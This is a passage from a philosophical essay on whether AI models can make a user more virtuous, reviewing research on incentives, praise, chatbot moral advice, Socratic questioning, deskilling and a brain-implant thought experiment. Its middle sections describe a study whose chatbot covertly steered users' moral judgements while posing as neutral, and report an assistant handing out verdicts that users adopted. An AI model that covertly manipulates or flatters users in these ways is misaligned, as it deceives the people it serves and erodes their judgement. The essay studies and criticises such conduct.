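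The most famous result outside the laboratory comes from *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), for which Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini observed ten day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks. Parents sometimes collected their children late, so a teacher had to stay behind. From the fifth week, six of the centres charged 10 shekels, then roughly three dollars, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents rose until it had about doubled. The centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week, but parents kept arriving late at the higher rate. There was no such increase at the four centres that never charged a fine.

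Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had treated the teacher's patience as a favour they shouldn't abuse, and that the fine turned it into a service they could buy. They also consider that the fine may have shown parents that the worst penalty they faced was mild. We can't tell which explanation is right, because nobody measured what the parents were thinking. Ten centres in one city is also a small sample, and a heavier fine might well have worked. Still, the result should worry anyone who wants to fine Daniel £5 for each lie. He might conclude that a lie costs £5, and might still think so after the fines stopped.

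In another of their experiments, reported in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), a small commission reduced charity collections more than a larger one did. Pairs of Israeli high-school students collected door to door. Unpaid pairs raised about 239 shekels on average. Pairs offered a commission of 1 per cent, paid from the researchers' own funds, raised about 154, and those offered 10 per cent raised about 219.

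The evidence on whether rewards increase blood donation is mixed. Hortal cites Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson (2008), who offered people in Sweden about seven dollars to become donors. The offer cut the number of women who agreed by almost half, while men showed no significant change. When people could give the money to a charity, the drop disappeared. But Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim (2013) reviewed field studies of 19 rewards for giving blood, and 18 of them had increased donations.

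An increase in donations doesn't show what happened to the donors' motives. A gift card might weaken someone's concern for patients and still bring him in, because he wants the gift card. The loss would show in his behaviour only if the gift cards stopped. Most of the evidence that incentives "work" therefore doesn't show whether they crowd out other motives, and researchers have to keep tracking donations after the incentives end.

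In *Incentives to Exercise* (2009), Gary Charness and Uri Gneezy paid one group of American students $25 to visit the university gym once. They offered a second group a further $100 for going eight more times over the next four weeks, and followed a control group. In the seven weeks after the payments ended, the students who had gone eight times made about 1.2 visits a week, up from 0.6 before the study. The control group and the students who had gone only once hardly changed. The whole increase came from students who had not been regular visitors before.

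This is the best evidence that payment can start a habit that lasts after the payment ends, but later studies were less encouraging. Dan Acland and Matthew Levy (2015) used a similar design at Berkeley and found a smaller habit, much of which disappeared over the winter holiday. Heather Royer, Mark Stehr and Justin Sydnor (2015) paid employees of a large American company to use its gym for four weeks, which had only a small lasting effect. They then let some of the employees put up their own money, which the employees would lose if they stopped going. Those employees were still exercising more several years later. Perhaps the payment got people to start going to the gym, and a commitment of their own kept them going.

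Exercise may also be unusually rewarding for those who try it. After eight visits, a student knows where the changing rooms are, feels less foolish on the machines, and may be sleeping better. Each of these gives him a reason of his own to return. If Daniel takes £250 to help Ruth, he may likewise discover that she was relieved and that he didn't miss the £200. But giving doesn't reliably lower his blood pressure, so discovering her relief can move him only if he already cares about it. The gym studies show that payment can remove an obstacle to a habit, but not that it can make someone care about other people.

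### Praise and labels

Praise is an outside influence too, but in these experiments it affected people differently from money. In the review by Deci, Koestner and Ryan, positive feedback increased the time people later spent on a task by about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was weaker in children. People learn from a compliment that they did well, and they don't usually act in order to receive it.

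Praising a person's character changes behaviour more than praising what he did. Richard Miller, Philip Brickman and Diana Bolen, in *Attribution versus Persuasion as a Means for Modifying Behavior* (1975), compared three classes of American fifth-graders. For about a week, adults told one class that its pupils were already tidy, and told a second that pupils ought to be tidy and why. The third class heard neither. The researchers then handed out wrapped sweets and counted the wrappers in the bin and on the floor. The children who had been told they were tidy dropped the least litter and were still tidier two weeks later, while the lectures had little lasting effect.

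The comparison is weakened because each treatment went to a whole class, so a tidy teacher or one bossy child could have made some of the difference. But Robert Kraut (1973) had already found a similar effect in adults giving to charity. A canvasser called at people's homes and told some of those who gave that they were charitable people. A week or two later, a different canvasser came for another charity, and the labelled donors gave more than the unlabelled ones. Among those who had refused the first canvasser, people told that they were uncharitable tended to give less.

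Joan Grusec and Erica Redler (1980) compared the two kinds of praise. Eight-year-olds gave away some of the marbles they had won in a game. An adult told some of them that giving was a nice thing to do, and told others that they were the kind of people who liked to help. Only the children praised as helpful people were more generous later, in different tasks. Among ten-year-olds, praise for the action worked just as well.

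Alfano builds his proposal on results like these. He calls the outcome "factitious virtue" and compares it to a placebo. People who are told they are generous come to see themselves that way and know that others expect it of them, so they act generously. The label should be plausible, and it works better when given in public.

The tidy class also complicates the preference for open argument over covert influence. The lectures gave those children reasons and the false compliment gave them none, but the compliment worked better. A defender of argument could reply that the compliment changed only what the children did. A child who bins a wrapper to be a tidy child has an ulterior motive, and if Daniel gives to be a generous man, he is thinking about himself rather than Ruth. This is a fair description at first, but it needn't stay true, because someone who gives often, for whatever reason, has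 more chances to notice how his gifts affect people.

Labels can also discourage people who fail to live up to them. Emily Foster-Hanson and colleagues (2020) asked some young children to "be helpers" and others "to help". After the children tried to help and failed, those asked to be helpers were less willing to try again. If the assistant has spent a month telling Daniel how generous he is, and he then refuses a friend in front of other people, he may decide the assistant was wrong about him.

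An assistant would be wrong to call Daniel generous when it has records of every gift he has refused. Parents who call a child generous a little early usually half believe it, and they will be there when she isn't generous. The assistant would be lying to Daniel, though for his own good. If he found out, he would have reason to doubt its later praise, including any he had earned. It could avoid this by praising only what he had done: "You asked Ruth whether she'd rather call it a loan." That is true and specific, and it draws his attention back to Ruth.

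### Telling a habit from a virtue

These studies vary a good deal in which of the tests for character they applied.

| Study | Followed people after the influence ended | Tested conduct in a new setting | Watched people who thought they were unobserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt-tip pens (Lepper and colleagues) | Yes, a week or two | No | Yes |
| Day-care fines (Gneezy and Rustichini) | Yes, four weeks | No | No |
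| Gym payments (Charness and Gneezy) | Yes, seven weeks | No | No |
| Energy letters (Allcott and Rogers) | Yes, years | No | No |
| Tidy classrooms (Miller and colleagues) | Yes, two weeks | No | Partly |
| "Charitable" donors (Kraut) | Yes, a week or two | Yes, another charity | No |

Persistence is the easiest to test, since the researcher only has to keep counting. Transfer is tested less often. Nobody checked whether the students who kept going to the gym also drank less, or whether the parents who came late for their children also became less considerate of their neighbours. Secret observation is common in laboratories but difficult elsewhere. It would be especially hard with Daniel, because his assistant sees all his payments and messages, and he could avoid being observed only by using cash, which the assistant wouldn't see.

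Suppose he passes anyway. Six months after the assistant stopped its presets, payments and compliments, he still gives to the fund, tips well, and leaves money for a colleague's leaving present without signing the card. He might be generous, or he might have acquired a habit of handing over £20 whenever anyone asks. Such a habit would also last, appear in many different situations, and need no audience.

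To tell these apart, a researcher would have to vary whether the money was needed. A generous person gives for good reasons and should stop when those reasons are absent, which is why Aristotle insists on giving to the right people, in the right amounts and at the right times. None of the studies in the table tested this. They measured drawing, visits and donations, and assumed that more was better. In a simple experiment on Daniel, Ruth could ask him for £200 for her rent, and in the same week an equally likeable friend could ask just as nicely for £200 to try to win back money he lost betting on horses. If the assistant has taught Daniel only a habit of giving, he will give the money to both.

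## Moral advice, persuasion and questioning by chatbots

Daniel needs judgement to distinguish Ruth's rent from a gambling debt. Presets and payments don't give him that judgement, but a conversation might. It can draw his attention to something he has missed and make him explain himself, which is how friends often help each other think. But it can also replace his judgement with someone else's, perhaps without his noticing.

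Suppose Daniel's manager has praised him in front of the whole office for a report. His colleague Leila wrote half of it, and Daniel hasn't told anyone. He later asks the assistant whether he has done anything wrong.

### Four ways to answer Daniel

The assistant could tell Daniel that he has, and that he should tell the manager tomorrow. If Daniel does so on the assistant's word, he is taking moral advice on trust. He knows what he is doing and chooses it. But Aristotle also requires him to choose the action for its own sake, and philosophers disagree about whether someone who relies on another person's moral judgement can do that.

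The chatbot could instead argue that Daniel should speak up because Leila did half the work, the praise could affect her next promotion, and the manager now believes something false. If Daniel follows the argument and speaks up because Leila deserves the credit, he meets Aristotle's conditions of knowledge and choice.

The assistant could instead ask Daniel questions without giving its opinion, such as what Leila expected to happen when she sent him her half, and whether he would mind if she had done the same to him. Daniel then has to find the answer himself, which gives him some practice in deliberating. He can meet the same two conditions as he could after an argument. No conversation could give him a settled character by tomorrow morning, because character forms through repeated action.

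The assistant could also persuade Daniel covertly, by deciding beforehand that he should own up and then asking only questions that lead there while claiming to be neutral. He may still know what he is doing and choose to speak up for Leila's sake, so covert persuasion can leave knowledge and choice intact. But it harms his practical wisdom, as the filtered inbox did, because he hasn't weighed what the assistant left out, perhaps a request from Leila to keep her name off the report.

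A chatbot's moral advice or questioning counts as an imposition when it would persuade the user whether or not they understood the reasons. If the chatbot tells a user that they did something wrong, a useful test is whether they would have agreed just as readily had it told them, equally confidently, that they had done nothing wrong. Questions can be tested by considering whether the chatbot would have asked the same ones if it had been steering the user toward the opposite conclusion.

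### Taking someone's word for it

The philosopher Alison Hills thinks there is something wrong with relying on other people's moral opinions, even when those opinions are right. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), she imagines Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but has begun to realise that it raises moral questions. Eleanor asks a friend instead of thinking about them further. The friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes her because the friend is usually reliable.

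Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but Eleanor doesn't understand why. Hills defines understanding as the ability to follow an explanation, give one in your own words, and work out what to think about a similar case. Eleanor can't do this, so if someone offered her a leather jacket, she would have to ring her friend again.

Nobody objects when a patient takes a doctor's word for the right dose. Hills thinks morality is different because we want people to do the right thing for the reasons that make it right, and to be able to justify themselves to others. If Daniel tells the manager about Leila only because the assistant advised it, he does what a fair person would do. But he isn't responding to Leila's claim to the credit, and he would have little to say if she asked why he had spoken up.

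Paulina Sliwa disagrees in *Moral Worth and Moral Knowledge* (2016), arguing that an action has moral worth when it comes from a concern to do what is right and knowledge that the action is right. A person can get that knowledge from somebody else. Daniel might have lain awake worrying that he had wronged Leila, asked for advice because he wanted to put it right, and then done something embarrassing because he had learned that he ought to. It would be harsh to give him no credit.

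Both seem to be right, but about different things. Sliwa explains that Daniel deserves some credit because he is conscientious, and plenty of people in his position would have avoided asking. But the argument about virtue concerns particular virtues. Just as Gardner's promise-keeper shows that he is trustworthy rather than generous, a man who shares the credit because he has learned that doing so is right shows that he is conscientious rather than fair. To be fully fair, Daniel would have to see what he owes Leila.

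Most requests for advice are less extreme than Eleanor's. Daniel already knows that Leila wrote half the report, and he probably suspects that this matters, or he wouldn't have asked. He may only be unsure whether it matters enough to justify an awkward conversation with his manager. If the assistant answers only that question, Daniel can still speak up for Leila's sake.

Aristotle allows for taking advice. Early in the *Ethics*, he quotes the poet Hesiod, who ranks the man who works everything out for himself first and the man who listens to good advice second, and calls the man who does neither useless. Later, Aristotle tells his readers to pay attention to the opinions of old and experienced people even when those people can't prove them, because experience has taught them to see correctly. This is a reason to trust someone with a record of good judgement, so it supports trusting a chatbot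 only if the chatbot has such a record.

### Advice with and without reasons

An assistant that gives reasons with its verdicts avoids Hills's objection only if people use the reasons. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl tested whether people do, using an online panel in May 2023. They used a standard dilemma in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path, killing him.

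Each participant read a piece of advice before judging whether it would be right to push the stranger. The advice said either that it was right to sacrifice one life for five or that it was wrong, and came either with several sentences of argument or with none. The researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor". They analysed the answers of 1,269 people who could correctly say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. The table gives the share of each group who thought it right to push the stranger.

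| Advice | Advised in favour | Advised against |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |
| "Moral advisor", with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| "Moral advisor", without an argument | 78% | 19% |

The direction of the advice had a large effect on participants' choices, but the researchers detected no effect from including an argument. Participants rated ChatGPT's advice as more plausible when it came with an argument (an average of 3.95 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 3.29 without one), but they didn't follow it more often. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people facing an unpleasant choice are glad of any way out, and find the advice plausible afterwards because they have followed it.

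Designers who hope to improve people by open argument cannot assume that adding good reasons to a verdict makes it rational persuasion. If users would have accepted the verdict without the reasons, their agreement is no evidence that they have understood them. Asking users would not settle the question, because they could repeat the reasons they had just read. The apparent argument may work as advice taken on trust, and by the definition used here it would then be an imposition, even if the reasons were honest.

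The experiment can't show that this happens generally. It used one imaginary case, which is famous because thoughtful people disagree about it, and participants read a transcript without being able to ask questions. The main considerations are that five lives are more than one and that pushing a man to his death is killing him. These are obvious enough that some participants who saw only a recommendation may have thought of them on their own. Because every participant received a recommendation, the experiment also didn't test whether reasons alone could change people's minds.

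The advice was unreliable. ChatGPT had written it in December 2022, when it would recommend or oppose the sacrifice depending on how the question was worded. Participants who followed the advice could not have learned from it what was right, so even on Sliwa's more generous view, they would deserve credit only for wanting to know. Krügel and colleagues report that ChatGPT later stopped taking sides on this dilemma. But participants followed the "moral advisor" at least as readily as ChatGPT, so the readiness to follow unreliable advice is not specific to chatbots.

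### Steering people with questions

If the problem is that assistants give moral verdicts, they could ask questions instead. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that did this. They instructed it to act as a neutral ethics coach while pushing people's moral judgements in a set direction, and never to reveal that direction.

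The 53 participants were young adults recruited through the University of Hong Kong. Each read eight short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job poorly, or a teacher hitting a sleeping pupil's hand with a ruler. They rated how immoral each case was, from 1 to 9, and how much punishment it deserved. After rating each case, they spoke aloud to a chatbot for five minutes and read its replies. The chatbot discussed the case with them in four of these conversations, while a different chatbot made small talk about topics such as cats and dogs in the other four. Participants then rated the case again, and 47 of them rated the cases once more about two weeks later.

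If someone's first rating was above 5, the chatbot tried to lower it, and if it was below 5, the chatbot tried to raise it. To make a case look less serious, it asked about things like the pressure the person in the case was under and whether the harm could be put right. To make a case look worse, it asked about foreseeable harm, the duties of the person's role, and what else they could have done. A good teacher might raise any of these points, but the chatbot would ask someone who gave the manager a 6 to think about his difficulties and someone who gave him a 4 to think about his duties.

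People's ratings moved in the direction the chatbot argued for. The average rating for cases it tried to excuse fell from 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the conversation, and to 6.81 two weeks later. Twenty-six people also had cases it tried to make look worse, and the average for those rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. Ratings after small talk hardly changed during the session. The effects ranged from 0.83 to 2.27 standard deviations, which researchers would call large, although the abstract gives the highest figure as 2.07. On the rating scale, the chatbot moved people about half a point towards leniency and a little over a point towards strictness.

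The design makes these figures hard to interpret. The chatbot nearly always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, so it never tried to make a harsh judge harsher. Five minutes of fair discussion might also have made people's ratings more moderate, and because the comparison was with small talk, the experiment can't separate the effect of steering from that of thinking about the case. Extreme ratings also tend to drift towards the middle on their own. Teng and colleagues checked for this and found no drift during the session, but by the follow-up, ratings above 5 had fallen in the small-talk cases too. Some of the lasting difference may therefore not be due to the chatbot. The researchers also say the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but the change between the second and third ratings was not statistically significant.

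Participants liked both chatbots equally and found them equally convincing, and Teng and colleagues conclude from this that participants were unaware of the influence. This is weak evidence, because a person can notice that a coach is leaning one way and still like the coach just as much.

Even if the whole effect is real, a lasting change of opinion is not yet a change of character. Participants judged what other people had done, in stories where they had nothing at stake themselves. A woman who now rates the manager's favouritism at 8 may still find a job for her own cousin. Aristotle thought this gap was common, and he described the incontinent person as someone who holds the right opinion but acts against it. The participants' views on punishment moved only slightly after the conversation, and on the main measure the effect had disappeared two weeks later, which suggests that the new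 opinions may not have been very deeply held.

The tests applied to nudges and rewards also apply here. The changed opinions persisted for two weeks. But the researchers asked about the same eight cases each time, so they couldn't tell whether anyone had become stricter about favouritism in general, and they didn't observe anyone's conduct. Opinions still matter for character, because a person who thinks favouritism is harmless has little reason to resist it. But to become fair, she would also have to act on the better opinion often enough for it to affect what she wants.

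### Users who ask for a verdict

In these two experiments, the researchers chose the aim of the advice or questions. Outside the laboratory, many users ask for a verdict themselves. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team used Claude models to classify the conversations so that no researcher had to read them.

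One of the things they looked for was what they call "value judgment distortion potential", which occurs when users hand their moral judgements over to the assistant. They distinguished three levels:

- Mild cases, in which the user occasionally asks for the assistant's opinion on a question of values but keeps the final say, made up about 1 in 70 conversations.
- Moderate cases, in which the user regularly relies on it to decide what is right or wrong, for example by asking whether they are a good person, made up about 1 in 210.
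- Severe cases, in which the user leaves moral judgement to it systematically, made up about 1 in 2,100.

Anthropic published these figures in its own summary of the research. Together they amount to roughly 1 conversation in 50, and most of those are mild enough to resemble asking a friend. The rates depend on how well the classifier distinguishes the levels. Its ratings were within one level of the human raters' more than 95 per cent of the time, but there are only four levels, including "none", so it could still have misclassified many mild cases as moderate.

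In the moderate and severe cases, users most often asked the assistant to judge somebody in their lives or their own behaviour, with questions like "am I wrong?" and "who is right?" The assistant gave its verdict, calling people's partners "toxic" or "manipulative" and sometimes dividing the blame for a quarrel into percentages. Users rarely objected. Sharma and colleagues could not confirm any case in which someone's values had been distorted, but their method could detect this only if the person recognised it and said so in the same conversation.

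A study of conversations with Claude found that some users had sent messages it drafted for them and then regretted it. "It wasn't me," some of them wrote. Signs that users had acted against their own values, including by sending these messages, appeared in 0.018 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 5,500. Daniel could easily do the same by asking the assistant for an apology to Leila and sending it word for word. She would have a good apology, much as his landlord in Lyon had an email in good French. The landlord lost nothing, because French grammar is a craft, but Leila might reasonably mind that Daniel hadn't thought about what he was sorry for.

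Anthropic describes these users as voluntarily giving up their own judgement, with Claude going along with it. Although nobody pushed them, the influence they asked for is still an imposition if they would have accepted the opposite verdict just as readily. It is much less serious than a threat, and they have less to complain about, but what they do as a result may fall short of virtue in the same way as an action done under threat.

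Users also seem to enjoy being given verdicts. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had adopted a judgement or taken an action that wasn't really their own. A company that trained its assistant on immediate approval could therefore unintentionally end up with one that hands out verdicts.

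### Advisors and Socratic assistants

Philosophers have designed assistants meant to leave more of the moral reasoning to the user. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) arranges the proposals on a range from machines that make moral judgements in place of people to machines that only help people make their own.

The "artificial moral advisor" that Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed in 2018 is meant to belong to the second kind. Users tell it their moral principles, and it advises them which action fits those principles best, judging as a well-informed and impartial observer would, without drawing on anyone else's values. If Daniel has told it that people should get credit for their work, it will advise him to speak up about Leila.

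But if Daniel has adopted his brother's view that people should look after themselves, the advisor may advise him to keep quiet. Galatolo and colleagues object that such a system could become an echo chamber, since it only helps people follow principles they already hold. Giubilini and Savulescu would exclude some principles, such as making others suffer as much as possible, but whoever chooses the exclusions is making moral judgements for the user. The other objection from Galatolo and colleagues, that the user still plays no part in the deliberation, seems more serious. Daniel supplies the goal and the advisor does the rest, including judging what the goal requires in his situation, which takes practical wisdom.

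Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a Socratic assistant in 2020 to avoid this. It reasons with users and gives them the considerations they need, but leaves the conclusion to them. Galatolo and colleagues think this is the right direction, but they also think Lara and Deckers don't explain what kind of reasoning the assistant should use.

Koralus gives a fuller account of good questioning, modeled on a philosophy tutor. A good tutor makes sure a student considers the central questions on a topic and ends up with a view that can hold up against them. The tutor's opinion affects which questions come up, but the student is free to answer them differently and may never learn what the tutor thinks.

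The chatbot in Hong Kong also did not disclose its aim, so secrecy alone can't distinguish a manipulator from a tutor. A tutor who noticed that a student was being too harsh on the manager would ask about the pressures the manager faced, and then about the employees he had passed over. The chatbot had instructions to press only one side. Koralus writes that "the sophist can superficially resemble the philosopher", and concludes that a system can support someone's search for the truth only if it is also looking for the truth.

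This requirement is hard for a user to check, because Daniel sees the questions the assistant asks but not the ones it leaves out. Koralus suggests that communities of inquirers should develop shared sets of questions for different subjects, and that users should own their systems, control how they work, and choose which communities to learn from. That would make it harder for a company or a government to steer everybody at once. But Daniel could still recreate the echo chamber by choosing a community of people who think the way his brother does.

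Koralus argues against personalised nudges partly because people who all receive different ones can't compare them or object to them together, but his own system would also be highly personalised. He can reply that its users would control it, whereas a nudge serves somebody else's purpose. Even so, a subtle bias in the questions it asks one person would be hard for anyone else to spot.

Some evidence suggests that a chatbot can change people's minds for the better. Koralus mentions a 2024 study in which Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people discuss a conspiracy theory they believed in with GPT-4. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average and was still lower two months later. But that chatbot argued for a conclusion, and it could appeal to checkable facts, whereas nobody can look up how much Daniel owes Leila.

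Researchers have also begun to test language models as moral assistants. Galatolo and colleagues gave 18 openly available models two kinds of task: working out what a general value, such as loyalty, required in a particular situation, and deciding whether an action fitted a given rule. The models assessed reasoning written by other AI models and also wrote their own. The best model scored about 62 out of 100 overall, and the models generally did worse at the first task, which comes closest to practical wisdom. The models were fairly small and are no longer recent, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. A second model marked the newly written reasoning, and it agreed with human judges only about three quarters of the time.

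Wu, Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs*, tested more capable models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave each of five models four characters: a Socratic questioner, a comforting "guardian angel", a rational counsellor, and a "virtue exemplar" meant to combine the strengths of the others. In each character, each model replied three times to each of six dilemmas, such as whether to report fraud at work. The researchers scored the 360 replies from 1 to 7 on six qualities, including support for the user's autonomy, help with thinking, and willingness to challenge.

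The researchers ranked the virtue exemplar first, although the Socratic questioner had the highest average score, 5.95 against 5.64. The questioner fell to third only after they lowered the scores of characters that did much better on some qualities than on others. An assistant that asks questions and withholds comfort will probably always score unevenly, and it isn't obvious that this makes it worse at helping people think. The scoring was also subjective, and the principal researcher did 80 per cent of it alone.

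None of these tests measured how users behaved later. Galatolo and colleagues had no users, and Wu and colleagues wrote the users' lines themselves. Krügel and colleagues asked for a judgement within minutes of the advice. Teng and colleagues asked for another rating after two weeks, while Sharma and colleagues learned what people had done only when users mentioned it. A model can produce excellent moral reasoning without improving the person who reads it, particularly if that person would have accepted the conclusion without the reasoning.

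### Losing the skill

People who rely on good advice for years might become worse at judging for themselves. The best-known version of this worry is in the philosopher Shannon Vallor's *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015). The word "deskilling" comes from studies of industrial work, where machines took over craftsmen's tasks and the skills died out. Vallor argues that moral skills are just as vulnerable. People learn to notice what matters in a situation and respond well through practice, and practical wisdom develops from these skills. If a robot looks after an ageing parent, the children get some rest, but they also miss much of what they might have learned about patience and care.

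Vallor's argument relies on the same view of habituation that explains how Nora learns generosity by sharing biscuits. If practice builds the ability to judge, a lack of practice should weaken that ability or prevent it from developing at all. A child who asks an assistant to settle every quarrel with her friends seems more at risk of never developing it. Vallor doesn't think the loss is inevitable. She holds that technology could also help people develop moral skills, depending on how they design and use it.

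Research on other skills gives her some support. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel. When working without the system, the doctors found growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised experiment, so something else may have caused the drop. And spotting a growth is mostly a matter of perception, although Aristotle would say that practical wisdom partly is too.

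Evidence about moral skill itself is much more limited. Some of the Claude users told it that they couldn't think for themselves, but people who struggle to make decisions may be more likely to ask for help. Sharma and colleagues also found that moderate and severe potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in the conversations that users had rated. They can't explain the increase, which may reflect a change in who leaves ratings.

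There are objections to Vallor's worry about losing moral skill. One is that losing a skill isn't always a loss of power: people who use GPS can no longer navigate by the stars, and they are no worse off for it. Sharma and colleagues make this point, but they exempt the skills people need to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values, and act on those judgements. Moral judgement is surely one of these skills, so the GPS comparison does little to answer the worry. The trolley experiment suggests a better objection. Its participants followed a few lines of advice from an unnamed stranger as readily as advice from ChatGPT. If people's moral judgement was already so easily led, they may have less skill to lose than Vallor fears.

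How an assistant helps may matter more than whether people use one. In *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics. Students who practised with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more of the practice problems correctly than students who practised without one, but scored 17 per cent lower on a later exam taken without a chatbot. Students whose chatbot gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the answers did even better in practice, and scored about the same on the exam as those who had practised without a chatbot.

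This is consistent with the argument for asking people questions rather than giving them verdicts, although the hints only prevented the harm and didn't make the students better at mathematics. A comparable study of moral judgement would give some people an assistant that told them what to do and others one that asked them questions. After several months, the researchers would take both assistants away and find out what people did when a colleague like Leila had a claim on them and they had nobody to ask.

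## Changing a person's character directly

An assistant can give Daniel advice, ask him questions or offer him money, but whether he changes is still up to him. Suppose it could change him without his help. On Tuesday night, while he sleeps, it uses a brain implant to copy into him some of the dispositions of Margaret, a volunteer at the hardship fund who has given sensibly for forty years. It strengthens his sympathy, weakens his attachment to money, and gives him her ability to tell who needs help and what kind. It doesn't ask his permission or alter his memories. It finishes by morning and never touches his brain again.

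On Wednesday Ruth asks Daniel for £200 for her rent, and another friend asks him for £200 to try to win back money he lost betting on horses. Daniel sends Ruth the money. He turns the other friend down, but visits that evening and sits with him. A year later Daniel is still like this, with strangers as well as friends, and when he has no reason to think anyone will find out.

### The altered Daniel and the three conditions

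Daniel knows what he is doing when he pays Ruth. He doesn't know why he has changed, but Aristotle's knowledge condition concerns the circumstances of an action, such as who will get the money. Many generous people couldn't say how they became generous either.

Daniel also chooses the gift for its own sake, because Ruth is short on her rent, so the argument from ulterior motives no longer applies. A payment gives him the wrong kind of reason for helping her, but the implant makes him respond to a reason that was already there. If Gardner is right that a good reason is no worse for having come from someone else, it is hard to see why the ability to respond to that reason would be worse for having come from someone else.

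The remaining requirement is a settled character. Daniel's is as firm as Margaret's, but he hasn't practised. In Book III, chapter 5 of the *Ethics*, Aristotle says that only a "thoroughly senseless person" could fail to know that states of character come from repeated activity. If practice is part of what a virtue is, Daniel doesn't have one. But Aristotle is probably describing how people become virtuous in a world without implants. His definition of virtue covers how a person is disposed, not how he came to be that way. In Book I he even considers whether happiness, which he thinks consists in virtuous activity, might be a gift from the gods. He leaves the question to another inquiry, so he presumably thought the idea made sense.

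A stronger argument for the impossibility claim appeals to practical wisdom, which Aristotle thinks takes experience. Daniel has had none of Margaret's experience, but he can do what it taught her to do. He sees that one friend needs money and the other needs company, and he can explain why. If Margaret forgot every family she had helped but kept her judgement, we would still call her wise.

The bioethicist John Harris doubts that anyone could build such an implant. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris (2010) points out that strong aversions, such as an aversion to people who torture those we love, can be part of a sound morality. He is sceptical that any intervention could remove only the bad ones. He adds that prejudices usually contain beliefs, so education is the obvious remedy. Daniel's stinginess also involves beliefs. He half agrees with his brother that people should look after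 themselves, so the implant would have to change his opinions as well as his feelings.

### Responsibility for one's own character

If the altered Daniel is generous, something may still be wrong with how he became so. In the same chapter of Book III, Aristotle argues that people are to blame for their vices. He says a careless man can't be excused on the grounds that carelessness is part of his character, because he became careless by living slackly, as others become unjust by cheating. He may be unable to change now. A person who has thrown a stone can't call it back, but throwing it was up to him. Aristotle admits that we control our characters less fully than our actions. We control how a character begins, but after that it develops too gradually for us to notice, as an illness does.

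Aristotle then considers an objection. Everyone pursues what looks good to them, and what looks good depends on their character. Perhaps some people are born with the ability to see what is truly good, which nobody could learn from anyone else. Aristotle answers that virtue would then be no more voluntary than vice, so people who want credit for their virtues can't deny responsibility for their vices. He concludes cautiously that we are "somehow partly responsible for our states of character".

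The old Daniel formed his own character by keeping his money for years when he could have shared it. The new Daniel got Margaret's moral perception overnight, and did no more to develop it than someone born with it. This counts against giving him credit for the perception, but not against his having it. The objection assumes that the lucky person sees well, and on that view his perception would be the finest of natural gifts.

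Daniel's share of the responsibility may also grow. Every gift he makes after Wednesday is voluntary, and according to Aristotle, voluntary actions form character. Suppose he keeps giving after an expensive boiler repair in March and after a friend never thanks him for a gift in May. By then his generosity is partly his own doing, even though he would never have started without the implant.

### Mele's Beth and Frankfurt's addict

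Alfred Mele, a philosopher of free will, described a similar case in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and enjoys nearly all of it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but has decided, after years of careful thought, that other things matter more to her. Their dean wants Beth to produce more, so he secretly hires brainwashers to give her Ann's values and erase any that compete with them. Beth wakes up devoted to philosophy, and when she reflects on her new values, she approves of them completely.

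Mele thinks that Ann's devotion is her own and that Beth's isn't, although their present outlooks don't differ. On this historical view, whether a person's values are her own depends partly on how she got them. The brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to control her own mental life, and the assistant did the same to Daniel.

Harry Frankfurt held that whether someone acts freely depends only on the present structure of his will. He acts freely when he wants to be moved by the desire that moves him. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, explains the view with Frankfurt's example of an unwilling drug addict. She wants the drug, but she also wants that desire not to move her, so when it does, she doesn't act freely. Daniel wants to help Ruth and is glad to want that, so on Frankfurt's view he helps her freely. Frankfurt accepted that if a manipulator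 gives someone a whole new character, that person is still morally responsible for the choices it leads him to make.

This is easier to accept when the new character is good. Suppose the assistant mistakenly copies Daniel's old dispositions into Margaret. On Wednesday she reads a desperate letter from a family, feels nothing, and throws it away. Few people would blame her as they would blame someone who had spent forty years becoming callous. But if the implant excuses Margaret, Daniel should lose some of his credit. Aristotle is surely right that we can't claim our virtues and disown our vices when the facts are the same.

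But we would still call what Margaret did callous. We might tell her family that the implant had made her callous, and we would keep her away from the fund's letters. The word describes how she now responds to people in need, and it remains accurate even if we don't blame her. Likewise, "generous" describes how Daniel now responds to them. Frankfurt's view therefore better explains whether someone has a virtue, and Mele's better explains how much credit they deserve for it.

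### Nora didn't choose her character either

Ordinary upbringing is a problem for the historical view. Daniel's niece Nora had no say in whether her father taught her to share. If values belong only to people who chose them, nobody's values are their own, including Nora's, because people can only choose values using values they already have.

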